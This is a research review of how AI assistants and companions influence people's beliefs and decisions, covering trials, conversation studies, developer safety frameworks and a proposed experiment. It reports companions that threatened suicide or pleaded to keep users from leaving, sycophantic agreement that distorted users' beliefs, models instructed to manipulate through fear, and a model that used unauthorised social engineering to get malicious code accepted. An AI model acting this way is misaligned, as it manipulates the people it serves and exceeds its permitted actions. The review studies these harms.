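In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 people who already had an AI companion on Replika or Character.ai to talk with a new chatbot once a week for four weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, with brief instructions to act as a companion and listen.

People's ratings of their own companion predicted how they rated the new chatbot. After one conversation, their average attachment to the new chatbot was 0.3 points lower than to their own companion on a 7-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap widened to 0.8 points in the second week and narrowed to 0.2 by the fourth. Hwang and colleagues conclude that users carry their feelings about one AI over to the next and can develop a similar relationship with it within a month.

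It is hard to believe that people became almost as attached to a chatbot in one conversation as to a companion they had used for more than a month. They may have rated what they expected from any AI companion, or given everything high ratings. Dropouts could also explain part of the later narrowing of the gap, because only 84 of the 110 people were left by the fourth week, and those who disliked the new chatbot had the least reason to stay.

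Ratings of the relationship's strength, such as whether the AI was irreplaceable, carried over less easily. The new chatbot scored 0.9 points below people's own companions after the first week and was still 0.8 points below after the fourth. Users may be warm and open with any new chatbot but take longer to feel that it is irreplaceable.

If feelings carry over even in part, people in experiments with unfamiliar chatbots may arrive with goodwill from earlier relationships, as well as general confidence in AI. Hwang and colleagues didn't measure persuasion, so they can't show whether this goodwill makes a new chatbot more persuasive.

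### From attachment to persuasion

Psychologists dispute whether these bonds are attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and others, who examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots. In classic attachment theory, attached people want to stay close to the other party, turn to them when distressed, draw on them for the confidence to explore, and suffer when separated. The reviewers concluded that the studies did not show attachment in this sense, or behavioural addiction. Because their review was not exhaustive, it does not establish that such bonds never form.

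The same doubt applies to Kirk and colleagues' description of dependence. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of it because these people grew sadder about the conversations ending while liking the AI less. Giving people a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one produced about one extra case for every 23 people. But they classified people only by the direction of each trend, so someone whose ratings barely moved could count as showing signs of dependence.

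Fondness might make people more receptive to persuasion even without attachment in the strict sense. Chaiken found that likeable speakers changed more minds among people with little at stake. However, *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that researchers have done surprisingly little direct testing of whether liking someone makes people comply with that person's requests.

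The effects on attachment were also small, so a month of ordinary warmth could make much difference to persuasion on average only if attachment made people much easier to persuade. The warm versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. For that to add even 1 percentage point to the average persuasion effect, someone who was 50 points sadder would have to be about 8 percentage points easier to persuade, which is nearly the whole effect of an average conversation in the Levers study.

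The limited evidence on that link points in both directions. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who saw a chatbot as warmer donated more at its request, though this may be because generous people judge chatbots more kindly. In their own experiment, warmth made an assistant less persuasive, and only trust in its competence was associated with greater persuasion. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth didn't make the AI seem more helpful, so it probably didn't increase trust in its competence either. The small exercise-coach trial by Li and colleagues and the lemonade study by Ischen and colleagues give only weak support for a positive link.

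An average could also hide a few users who are very attached and much easier to influence. Trials like these are poorly suited to finding such users because most participants had not sought a companion and knew the conversations would soon end.

The published results also don't show what happens when a friendly AI stops agreeing with its user. The warm versions of Llama were more sycophantic, and most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the AI that affirmed them. A companion that people like for its agreement might have a lot of influence when it encourages something they already want to do, but much less when it argues against doing it.

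## Evidence from everyday use: surveys, interviews and conversation records

Records of ordinary use include people who turn to an AI in a crisis or ask it to make their decisions, so these records can show strong influence that the companionship trials could have missed. But nobody assigned these people to use an AI, so it is hard to tell what the AI changed.

### Users who hand over their judgement

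Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which a user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or does next.

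A small model first filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe. For example, someone who sometimes asked "should I send this now?" counted as a mild case of handing over actions, while someone who outsourced decisions in many areas of life counted as a severe one. These are the approximate rates in Anthropic's summary of the study:

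| What the AI could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day involving beliefs about reality alone. The rates of severe cases are rather uncertain. When the researchers checked the model against human raters, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's, so rating a moderate case as severe would have counted as agreement. If the model rated one in ten moderate cases about reality as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the cases about reality that it rated severe.

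Even fewer conversations showed evidence that this potential had been realized. In about 720 conversations (0.048%), users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In about 270 (0.018%), users appeared to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative an AI-written message they later regretted. The true numbers could be higher, since users who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot.

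In the persuasion experiments, the AI usually argued for a position the researchers had chosen. In these conversations, users mostly asked for a verdict or a script and accepted what they got. When the AI distorted someone's beliefs about reality, it did so most often by agreeing with what they already suspected and seldom by making things up. Agreeing takes much less skill than arguing, so a weaker model might have had much the same effect.

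### Whether these cases come from attachment

Cases were most common in personal and emotional conversations. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with under 1% of those about software. Such potential was also more common when users showed signs of attachment, dependence or distress, or treated the AI as an authority. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, those in which the user seemed attached to the AI or deferred to its authority were especially likely to show that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against their values.

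This fits the idea that a bond makes people easier to influence, but the same model rated both the bond and the influence from the same transcript, and the definitions overlap. "You know better than me" counted as a sign that a user saw the AI as an authority, while repeatedly asking "what should I do" counted as handing over actions. A user who wrote both would raise the correlation even if neither caused the other. Desperation for help might also lead someone whose marriage is breaking down both to become attached to a chatbot and to let it make decisions.

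Anthropic's summary describes these users as seeking guidance repeatedly, and some conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges. But the researchers couldn't link one conversation to the next, so they couldn't tell a user's first chat from a later one. The study therefore can't show whether people defer more as they get to know an assistant.

Changes over time are also hard to attribute to either capability or trust. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have come to trust the AI more, or become more willing to discuss personal problems. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the models to explain all of it.

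People gave these conversations more thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to regret acting on the AI's words, but not when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Because developers use people's preferences in post-training, models could learn to take over decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the preference models that Anthropic trains for use in post-training. Selecting replies with it did not much change how often they were disempowering.

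### Companions that discourage users from leaving

Interviews can cover a longer period of a relationship than a single transcript. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Some had used companion apps such as Replika, and others general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

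The companions often ended a message with another question, wrote that they needed the user, or asked for reassurance. When one woman told a companion on Character.AI that she wanted to end the relationship, it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She left anyway, but said she was now afraid to start another relationship. A second woman began to doubt her decision to delete Replika after its farewell message. A man who wanted to leave another app went back because its characters seemed so lifelike.

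Chen and Hiniker argue that companies have designed companions to hold on to users because this is profitable. The interviews show how the companions behaved, but not why. For example, a user had based the companion that threatened suicide on a mentally ill character in a book, so the threat may have come from that role rather than from the company's design. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, so this behaviour doesn't always keep users from leaving.

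One interview suggests that an AI can gain a bigger say in someone's life by agreeing with them. A woman told her AI companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that backing away was a smart way to protect herself. She said she then trusted it more and asked for its judgement more often. Another woman turned to her companion because it would take her side against her boyfriend. Neither account shows the companion changing a view the woman already held.

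People also changed their behaviour without believing anything new. One user's AI companion sent jealous messages about her real boyfriend, so she started calling him her "boy best friend" when chatting with it, much as she might manage a jealous partner. A survey of her opinions would not have detected this influence.

The researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people who had posted about their relationships. A sample like this can show that these things happen but not how common they are.

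### Why heavy users may look more influenced

Surveys can measure how common AI use is and compare heavy users with light ones. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 Common Sense Media estimate that 52% of American teenagers interacted with AI companions at least a few times a month. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites a survey in which people who used chatbots more often were also more attached to them. But people choose how much to use a chatbot, and whatever leads them to use it may also make them follow its advice.

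Suppose 1,000 people trust AI and 1,000 are wary of it. Of the trusting people, 80% become heavy users, compared with 20% of the wary ones. Trusting people follow an AI's advice 60% of the time and wary people 20% of the time, however much they use it.

| | Trusting people | Wary people | Advice followed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 800 | 200 | 52% |
| Light users | 200 | 800 | 28% |

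Heavy users follow the advice 52% of the time, which is the average of 800 people who follow it 60% of the time and 200 who follow it 20% of the time. Their rate is 24 percentage points higher than that of other users because they are a more trusting group, although use has had no effect on anyone.

In this example, a researcher could remove the false effect by comparing heavy and light users who trust AI equally. But if months of good answers had made some people more trusting, that comparison would hide a real effect of use. The researcher would need to know how much people trusted AI before they started using it, and few surveys of everyday users can provide that. Selection can also make the effect of use look smaller than it is. If people who enjoy arguing with a chatbot use it most, heavy users will look hard to persuade even if use makes each of them a little more receptive.

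Memory makes the comparison even harder. Fabes and colleagues point out that an assistant that learns from its user will have changed somewhat between the tenth conversation and the 500th.

Model updates could help separate the effects of capability and relationship. When a company replaces the model behind an assistant, the model's capability changes while users keep the same history with the product. If both long-standing users and newcomers started following the assistant's advice more often that week, capability would be a likely reason. If only long-standing users did, the better model's added influence might depend on the trust they already had. This comparison would work only if the update didn't also change the assistant's personality or attract a different kind of user.

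### Experts who followed an AI's choices

Random assignment avoids the selection problem, and researchers can use it in settings close to ordinary work. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report one such trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic summarises in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). They asked 50 analysts with experience of causal inference (estimating what causes what from data) to work with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The analysts had to estimate how much an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending the programme.

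The analysts made four choices that had no single right answer. For example, they could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know that it had an assigned preference.

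Analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. So 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Compared with a neutral agent, the average shift would be half as large, at 36 points.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers had not planned this analysis. If the result holds up, an AI can affect a conclusion without arguing for it, by influencing the technical choices that lead to it.

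Most analysts did not seem to notice, or at least didn't mention it. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Herdağdelen and colleagues say that the analysts may have been persuaded or may just have gone along. The repeated arguments don't show which, because an analyst who went along to save time would still need a reason to write down.

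The agent's position in the work probably mattered a good deal. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who already had a view gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, though an opinion formed a few minutes earlier about an unfamiliar farm may be easy to drop.

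The analysts' trust in AI made no reliable difference to how far they followed the agent, and neither did their experience or education, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. With only 50 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The report also says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The analysts therefore had good reason to rely on the agent for most of the work, and they may have kept relying on it where its answer was no better than theirs. If so, the agent's influence would come from its capability at the job rather than its skill at persuasion.

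The trial has clear limits. The researchers told the agent to prefer certain choices, used a single task with artificial data, and registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. Still, the agent wasn't neutral without an assigned preference, as it made the same five choices in 91% of test runs. If many analysts use the same agent, it could unintentionally push them all toward the same choices.

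### Whether persuasive skill becomes influence

The agent had an advantage over most persuaders because the analysts already had it open in front of them. Simon calls persuading someone the "easy" part. He expects two bottlenecks, getting attention and shifting settled views, to limit both harmful uses of AI persuasion, such as political manipulation, and helpful ones, such as talking people out of smoking.

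Campaign costs give this some support. Simon cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. An AI conversation costs very little to run, so most of the $48 to $75 is presumably spent on getting voters to take part. A more persuasive model would lower the cost per persuaded voter, but campaigns would still have to find people willing to talk to it.

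Simon's argument works well for a campaign chatbot but much less well for an assistant that people already consult, because getting people's attention is mostly not a problem for such an assistant, at least on the subjects they bring to it. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study started the conversations themselves and asked what to do. Sharma and colleagues also cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026), a study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude found that more than half involved people handing over consequential tasks.

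Those subjects are mostly practical. In Anthropic's data, about 40% of Claude conversations involved software development, while relationships, health, and society and culture each came up in fewer than about 8%. An assistant therefore has many more chances to influence how people write code than how they vote. A small share of hundreds of millions of users is still a lot of people, but those who ask about an election may already have firm views, in which case Simon's second bottleneck would still apply. It matters less for a question like which pension provider to choose, because many people don't already have a view on it.

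Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots could make access matter even more, because people give them tasks as well as questions. If a woman asks her agent to renew her home insurance, and it picks a company and pays, the agent has decided where her money goes without having to persuade her. If she reviews three quotes first, the agent has still chosen which three she sees. The number of people using such agents indicates how many could be influenced this way, but not how many are, because it includes both people who check every purchase and people who check none.

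## What current evaluations test and what they leave out

Developers and public bodies mostly test persuasion the way the single-conversation experiments do, with paid participants talking to an unfamiliar chatbot. They disagree about whether persuasion is dangerous enough to test before every major release.

### What developers have committed to test

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they will check for before releasing a model. The beta version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion on a scale from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave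 injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raises need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating influence operations, and that it would keep studying models' "persuasive and relational capabilities". But under this framework, no level of persuasiveness triggers extra safeguards before a release. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk and might now see it as a matter for society and regulators.

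Influence that comes from trust would be especially unlikely to meet the last criterion. An assistant that gains people's trust over a year does no damage at any one moment, and people can stop using it. That is a good reason to treat it differently from a biological weapon, but not to measure it less often, because people can easily overlook a harm that builds up slowly.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025. A representative said the company had developed new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings, enough that it could reasonably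 lead to severe harm. The company assesses new frontier models against its thresholds before their first external release.

Google describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, partly because this kind of harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. The definition refers to changes "over the course of interactions with the model", which could include months of use, but the tests Google has published take a single sitting.

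### Google DeepMind's tests

Akbulut and colleagues ran those tests as nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance studies, participants believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary £1,000 (or a similar sum in local currency) between a steady fund and a risky one, then discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns while the model pursued a hidden goal of favouring one fund. Afterwards they divided the money again, and could either keep a small bonus or invest it in the strategy they had chosen. Other participants discussed public policies or fictional food supplements.

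About a third of the participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another third talked with a model that had the same goal but instructions not to deceive, and the rest read one-sided cards. On policy and finance, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did. The model did worse on health. Among participants who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted supplement, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened their preference for it less often than the cards did. The health cards were written to look like reviews from focus groups, which may have made them unusually convincing.

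Instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of its policy replies containing at least one manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but didn't make the model significantly better at changing beliefs about policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, although the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to influence in another.

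King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind plans to test audio, video, images and AI agents next, and is exploring how to ethically test persuasion on deeply held personal beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues write that companionship and romance may also be settings worth studying.

### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

Anthropic published a persuasion study in April 2024. Jones and colleagues list it among the early experiments in which people read AI-written paragraphs instead of having a conversation. Anthropic's 2026 work includes Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations and the trial in which data analysts followed an agent's choices. Both are closer to ordinary use than a persuasion test, but neither compared new users with long-standing ones.

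The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run most of the large human studies. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports dozens of them in two years, with more than 80,000 participants. Gausen, who works there, says the institute prefers randomised trials to automated tests because an automated test can detect a persuasive argument in a model's reply but can't show whether it works, which depends on the listener and what they already thought. Simulated listeners can also change how the model behaves. Gemini used manipulative tactics more often when Akbulut and colleagues replaced real participants with simulated ones.

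This table compares the main kinds of test:

| Test | Audience | Contact with the AI | Earlier history with it | Outcome | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | None, or simulated users | One reply or one simulated chat | None | The model's behaviour | None |
| Anthropic, 2024 | People | One written message | None | Agreement | None reported |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | People | One chat | None | Beliefs, commitments, use of a bonus | None reported |
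| AISI, Levers study | People | One chat | None | Agreement | One month, for some |
| AISI, contests with human experts | People | Short chats | None | Agreement, donations | About 5 to 10 months |
| AISI, companionship trial | People | 20 chats in four weeks | Built during the trial | Attachment, reliance, beliefs about AI | None after the final survey |

The companionship trial by Kirk and colleagues is the only one in the table that gave people time to form a relationship, but its persuasion results are still unpublished.

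### How each omission could bias the results

If familiarity makes people more receptive, evaluations that leave out existing relationships will underestimate AI influence. That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and in the flood-barrier experiment a warm manner made an assistant less persuasive. Estimates are probably most wrong for the few people who are very attached to an AI, since a test with an unfamiliar chatbot wouldn't reveal their attachment.

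Tests on people who have never used an assistant can underestimate or overestimate its influence, since confirmed successes raise that influence over time and confirmed mistakes lower it. People presumably keep using the assistants that serve them well, so these tests should underestimate the influence of a popular assistant and overestimate the influence of one whose users have found that it is often wrong.

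Most participants never learn during the test whether the AI was right, so even a consistently wrong advisor keeps its influence. Tests of a misleading AI therefore overstate how long its influence would last on subjects where users soon discover mistakes, such as recipes, but much less so where mistakes take a long time to discover, as with pensions. Tests understate the influence of an assistant that gives good advice, because participants never see its successes confirmed.

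Paying people to talk to a chatbot could overstate how many people it would reach outside an experiment while understating its effect on each of them. AISI points out that the strongest effects in the Levers study came from long conversations full of information, which people may not choose to have outside an experiment. But someone who wants advice may be more receptive than a person paid to sit through an argument.

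In nearly all these tests, researchers give the AI a side to argue for. That works for measuring what a campaign or a fraudster could do with a model, but it exaggerates how hard an ordinary assistant pushes its users. It also misses unassigned influence, which could come from default choices like those of the agent in the analysts' trial. In mid-2026, according to AISI, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering, without authorisation, to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

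Participants who know that an AI wants to change their minds may resist it, which would make the estimate too low. Google DeepMind avoided this by hiding the goal. In *Just the Facts*, however, a warning made no detectable difference.

Current evaluations almost entirely leave out competing voices, which makes their estimates too high. Google DeepMind forbade participants to leave the browser window so that they couldn't discover that the charities in its study were invented. In an election, a voter hears from both sides. If she talked to two chatbots that each had an effect of 8 percentage points, but in opposite directions, the effects might roughly cancel out. An assistant she consults in private faces less competition, particularly if she has stopped asking her friends.

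Measuring attitudes instead of actions could bias an estimate in either direction, because the techniques that change opinions most are often not the ones that change behaviour most. The Google DeepMind studies show this across subjects, with results that nobody could have predicted from the belief ratings alone. On policy, the AI made people more willing to sign a petition than the cards did, but it didn't detectably raise donations. On finance, it made people more willing to invest their bonus but not to consult a financial adviser. On health, it changed some beliefs but neither of the actions.

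### Whether short tests give estimates that are too low or too high

The argument that current evaluations underestimate AI influence starts from how people use assistants. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and Brown, 2024) lists prolonged interaction among the features that give AI persuasion a new kind of risk. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes how people who treat an AI as a colleague or romantic partner may come to trust it, ask for its advice and defer to it, and how advertisers could then pay to influence what it recommends. A one-off test would miss all of these steps, most of the effect of repetition, and the advantage an assistant has from being present when someone makes a choice.

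Across their experiments with strangers, Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. This is a correlation, but it suggests that an assistant that has learned what its user likes to hear might be more persuasive than one that has to guess.

The experimental conditions remove most of the obstacles a persuader normally faces. Participants have to listen, nobody argues for the other side, and researchers usually measure the effect before it has faded. *Lies, Damned Lies* also gives the case for small effects in practice. Advertisers, campaigns and governments have spent decades refining persuasion, so AI might add little to what they can already do. Tadepalli adds that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it with visible success. His argument is better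 at ruling out large effects on elections than small effects on millions of private decisions, which would be hard to detect.

These arguments are mostly about different systems. Short tests probably overestimate what an unfamiliar campaign chatbot can achieve. They may well underestimate the influence of an assistant that people have trusted for a year, but this is much less certain because nobody has compared such an assistant's influence with that of an unfamiliar one.

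### An experiment that would separate capability from relationship

Researchers could measure both by varying them in the same trial. Suppose every participant uses an assistant called Robin for ten minutes each weekday for a month, for everyday tasks unrelated to politics. On the last day, everyone discusses the same housing law with an AI that argues for it. Half of them talk to Robin, and the other half talk to an assistant they have never used. Within each half, a coin flip decides whether a weak model or a strong one writes the replies. This produces four groups:

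| | New assistant | Month-old assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | A | B |
| Strong model | C | D |

If the letters stand for each group's average agreement with the law, C − A is the effect of capability, B − A is the effect of a month-long relationship, and (D − B) − (C − A) is the interaction. These correspond to b, c and d in the equation at the start of this report.

Every participant needs to spend the month with Robin, including those who will meet a new assistant at the end, because otherwise the groups would also differ in how much practice they had with AI. The same model should run Robin for everyone until the last day. If the strong model ran it all month for some participants, it would probably give them better advice and earn more trust, so the trial couldn't separate the effect of better arguments from the effect of a better track record. A developer who wanted to know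 the total effect of an upgrade could still give some participants the strong model all month.

Participants might notice when a different model takes over, so researchers would have to match its tone and reply length to Robin's, and ask afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. Robin also has information about the user that a new assistant lacks, which could improve its arguments. Giving the new assistant the same notes would make the comparison fairer, though people may find it unsettling that an unfamiliar assistant has details about their past month.

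The researchers should measure more than agreement. They could also offer participants a real petition to sign, then measure both agreement and behaviour again a month later. Before assigning anyone to a persuader, they could ask which assistant each person would rather consult about the law, to find out whether the relationship affects which assistant people choose to listen to.

### How many people it would take

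Suppose that agreement ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance (80% "power") of detecting a 3-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. To compare two equal groups, they need this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 3² ≈ 700

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true 3-point effect has an 80% chance of reaching that threshold if it equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

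The researchers would estimate the main effect of capability, which is its average effect across new and month-old assistants, by comparing everyone who got the strong model with everyone who got the weak one. That takes about 1,400 people, or 350 in each of the four groups. The same people are enough to estimate the main effect of the relationship, because each person counts in both comparisons.

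Detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 5,600 people, four times as many. With 350 people in a group, the group's average has a standard error of 20 ÷ √350, or about 1.07 points. A main effect compares the average of two groups with the average of two others, and averaging cancels out some of the chance error, so its standard error is also 1.07. The interaction is a difference between two differences. It uses all four group averages at full weight, so their errors build up:

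√(1.07² + 1.07² + 1.07² + 1.07²) ≈ 2.14

The standard error of the interaction estimate is twice as large, and halving it takes four times as many people because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A trial of 1,400 people would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the interaction, so a finding of "no significant interaction" would be weak evidence that none exists.

The required sample of 5,600 depends heavily on the assumptions. If the interaction were 1.5 points instead of 3, the trial would need about 22,000 people. It would also need about 22,000 to detect a 3-point interaction in petition signing if about 20% of people signed, because a yes-or-no outcome at that rate has a standard deviation of 40 points. Measuring agreement before the conversation would allow a smaller trial by accounting for much of the variation between people. If ratings before and after the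 conversation correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first rating reduces the required sample from 5,600 to about 2,850.

### Cost, dropout and model updates

Twenty ten-minute sessions for each of 5,600 people would take about 18,700 hours. Paying them £10 an hour would cost a little under £190,000, excluding the cost of running the models and the final survey. That is a lot for a university laboratory but not for a large institute. If each of the 76,977 people in the Levers study spent 15 minutes on it, that study took slightly more participant time in total.

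Dropout could add a good deal to the number of people the researchers need to recruit. They would need about 6,150 at the 91% completion rate in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and about 18,000 at the much lower rate in the Italian study of weekly chats. If people who dislike Robin drop out, the remaining participants will also be fonder of it than typical users. Assigning people to a new or familiar assistant only on the last day would keep dropout from making the groups unequal, but the results would still apply only to people willing to stay for a month. Researchers could pay those who stopped using Robin to come back for the final conversation.

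A company could change or withdraw a model during the trial, and participants might then be reacting to the update. Researchers can avoid this by using a fixed version or a model that they run themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama. However, newer models may have surpassed the strong model by the time the results appear. The trial would still estimate how much a given improvement matters among strangers and familiar users, but a later improvement of another kind might have a different effect.

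### The ethics of building trust in order to use it

The experiment would have to encourage people to rely on an assistant and then use that reliance to change their minds. Short studies already involve some deception. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues told participants on the consent form that deception was necessary and that they would get a full explanation at the end. Akbulut and colleagues hid the AI's goal and invented the products, then gave people a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure they had understood. An internal review board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. The researchers also ruled out causing real harm, so they used bonuses and supplements to stand in for larger losses.

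An explanation at the end may not be enough after a month with Robin. Someone who has grown attached would learn that the researchers had planned to exploit the friendship, and might trust other sources of help less. Researchers could reduce the risk by choosing a law on which reasonable people disagree, allowing the AI to use only accurate claims, and excluding people in distress. They could also tell participants at the start that Robin may at some point try to change their opinion, without saying when or about what. That warning might make people more guarded, in which case the trial would underestimate how much a trusted assistant could influence users who had no warning.

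Another design would use relationships that already exist. An AI company could invite people who have used its assistant for a year, with their consent, and randomly assign them to discuss the law with either their own assistant or an unfamiliar one that runs on the same model. This would measure how much more or less an AI they know can change their views, and it would include much stronger attachments than researchers could reasonably set out to create. It wouldn't show how the year of use affected them, because they chose to spend it with that assistant and people who disliked it have left.
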